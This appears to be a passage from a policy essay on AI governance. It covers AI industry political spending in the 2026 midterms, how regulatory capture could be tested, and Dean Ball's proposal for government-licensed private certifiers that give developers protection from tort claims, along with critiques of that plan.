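The industry spends far more on elections. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Of the two main AI networks, Leading the Future opposes strict regulation and Public First supports more of it. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company provided much of Leading the Future's money.

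The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He lost his primary in June. Other state legislators may have concluded that regulating AI would hurt their careers, although Bores said the spending had made AI a bigger issue.

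The general election went less well for the industry. Its super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Most of the Republicans they backed lost, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million. Their candidates won the safe seats, but most of the money spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

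None of this meets the test for capture that Carpenter and Moss proposed. The spending shows that companies want to influence policy, but the test also requires showing that they moved a particular rule away from the public interest. For example, California's legislature removed a yearly audit requirement from SB 53. To show that this was capture, a critic would have to make the case that the audits serve the public, and then find evidence that developers worked to remove the requirement and that legislators would probably have kept it otherwise. Counting articles or dollars cannot settle this, but drafts, emails and interviews with legislative staff might.

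The lack of proof does not clear the companies either, because much lobbying happens in private and a developer has little need to spend money on officials who already agree with it.

### Licensed private certifiers

Ball doubts that a conventional regulator could keep up with AI or stay out of politics. He proposes that the government license private organisations to do most of the work:

1. A public commission licenses several private certifiers, after checking their expertise and their independence from the industry.
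2. A developer may choose to join one. The certifier sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits for injury or damage, when the harm comes from somebody else's misuse of its model.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully or is grossly negligent, and the certifier can withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards.
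5. The commission reviews the certifiers regularly. If it revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer that relied on that certifier loses its protection.

Developers would get the protection in return for joining. Ball argues that without it, judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards for AI, one unusual case at a time. He compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers are generally not liable for what criminals do with them. The protection would not cover what a developer's own models do, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July attack. State attorneys general could also still bring consumer-protection cases.

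The plan has some advantages over ordinary auditing. The commission would supervise the certifiers, as the PCAOB supervises company auditors. Competing certifiers could also try different methods, which is sensible when nobody knows which safety tests work best.

But developers would choose their certifiers, and certifiers would need to attract developers. There are only a handful of leading developers, so losing one could ruin a certifier. Ball argues that developers will avoid a lax certifier because a disaster at one of its clients could end the protection for all of them. This assumes that a developer can tell how strictly a certifier treats its other clients, whose audits would involve trade secrets. It also assumes that the commission would be willing to revoke the certifier's licence. If one certifier covered half the industry, the commission would face the same difficulty Google had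 with Symantec.

Ball admits that certifiers would probably have to hire people from the industry. He suggests requiring these hires to sell their shares in AI developers and limiting how many of them a certifier employs. These measures would reduce financial conflicts of interest but would do less to change how these people think. Wei and colleagues warn that companies can capture private auditors in much the same ways as public agencies, and one of their experts noted that auditors and companies already attend the same events.

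With this protection in place, people harmed by a criminal who used a certified model might be able to sue only the criminal, who may have no money or may never be found. Ball replies that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims anyway, which is an argument for a better compensation scheme. He does suggest ending the protection above a certain level of damage, for example $500 million. That would keep some pressure on developers to prevent the worst disasters, but even a large developer might be unable to pay for one.

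Joining would also be optional, so a developer that did not fear lawsuits could stay out. The commission could make certification compulsory and assign each developer a certifier who is paid from a common fund. That would be closer to the system that worked in Gujarat, but it would remove most of the competition and choice that Ball considers the point of the plan.
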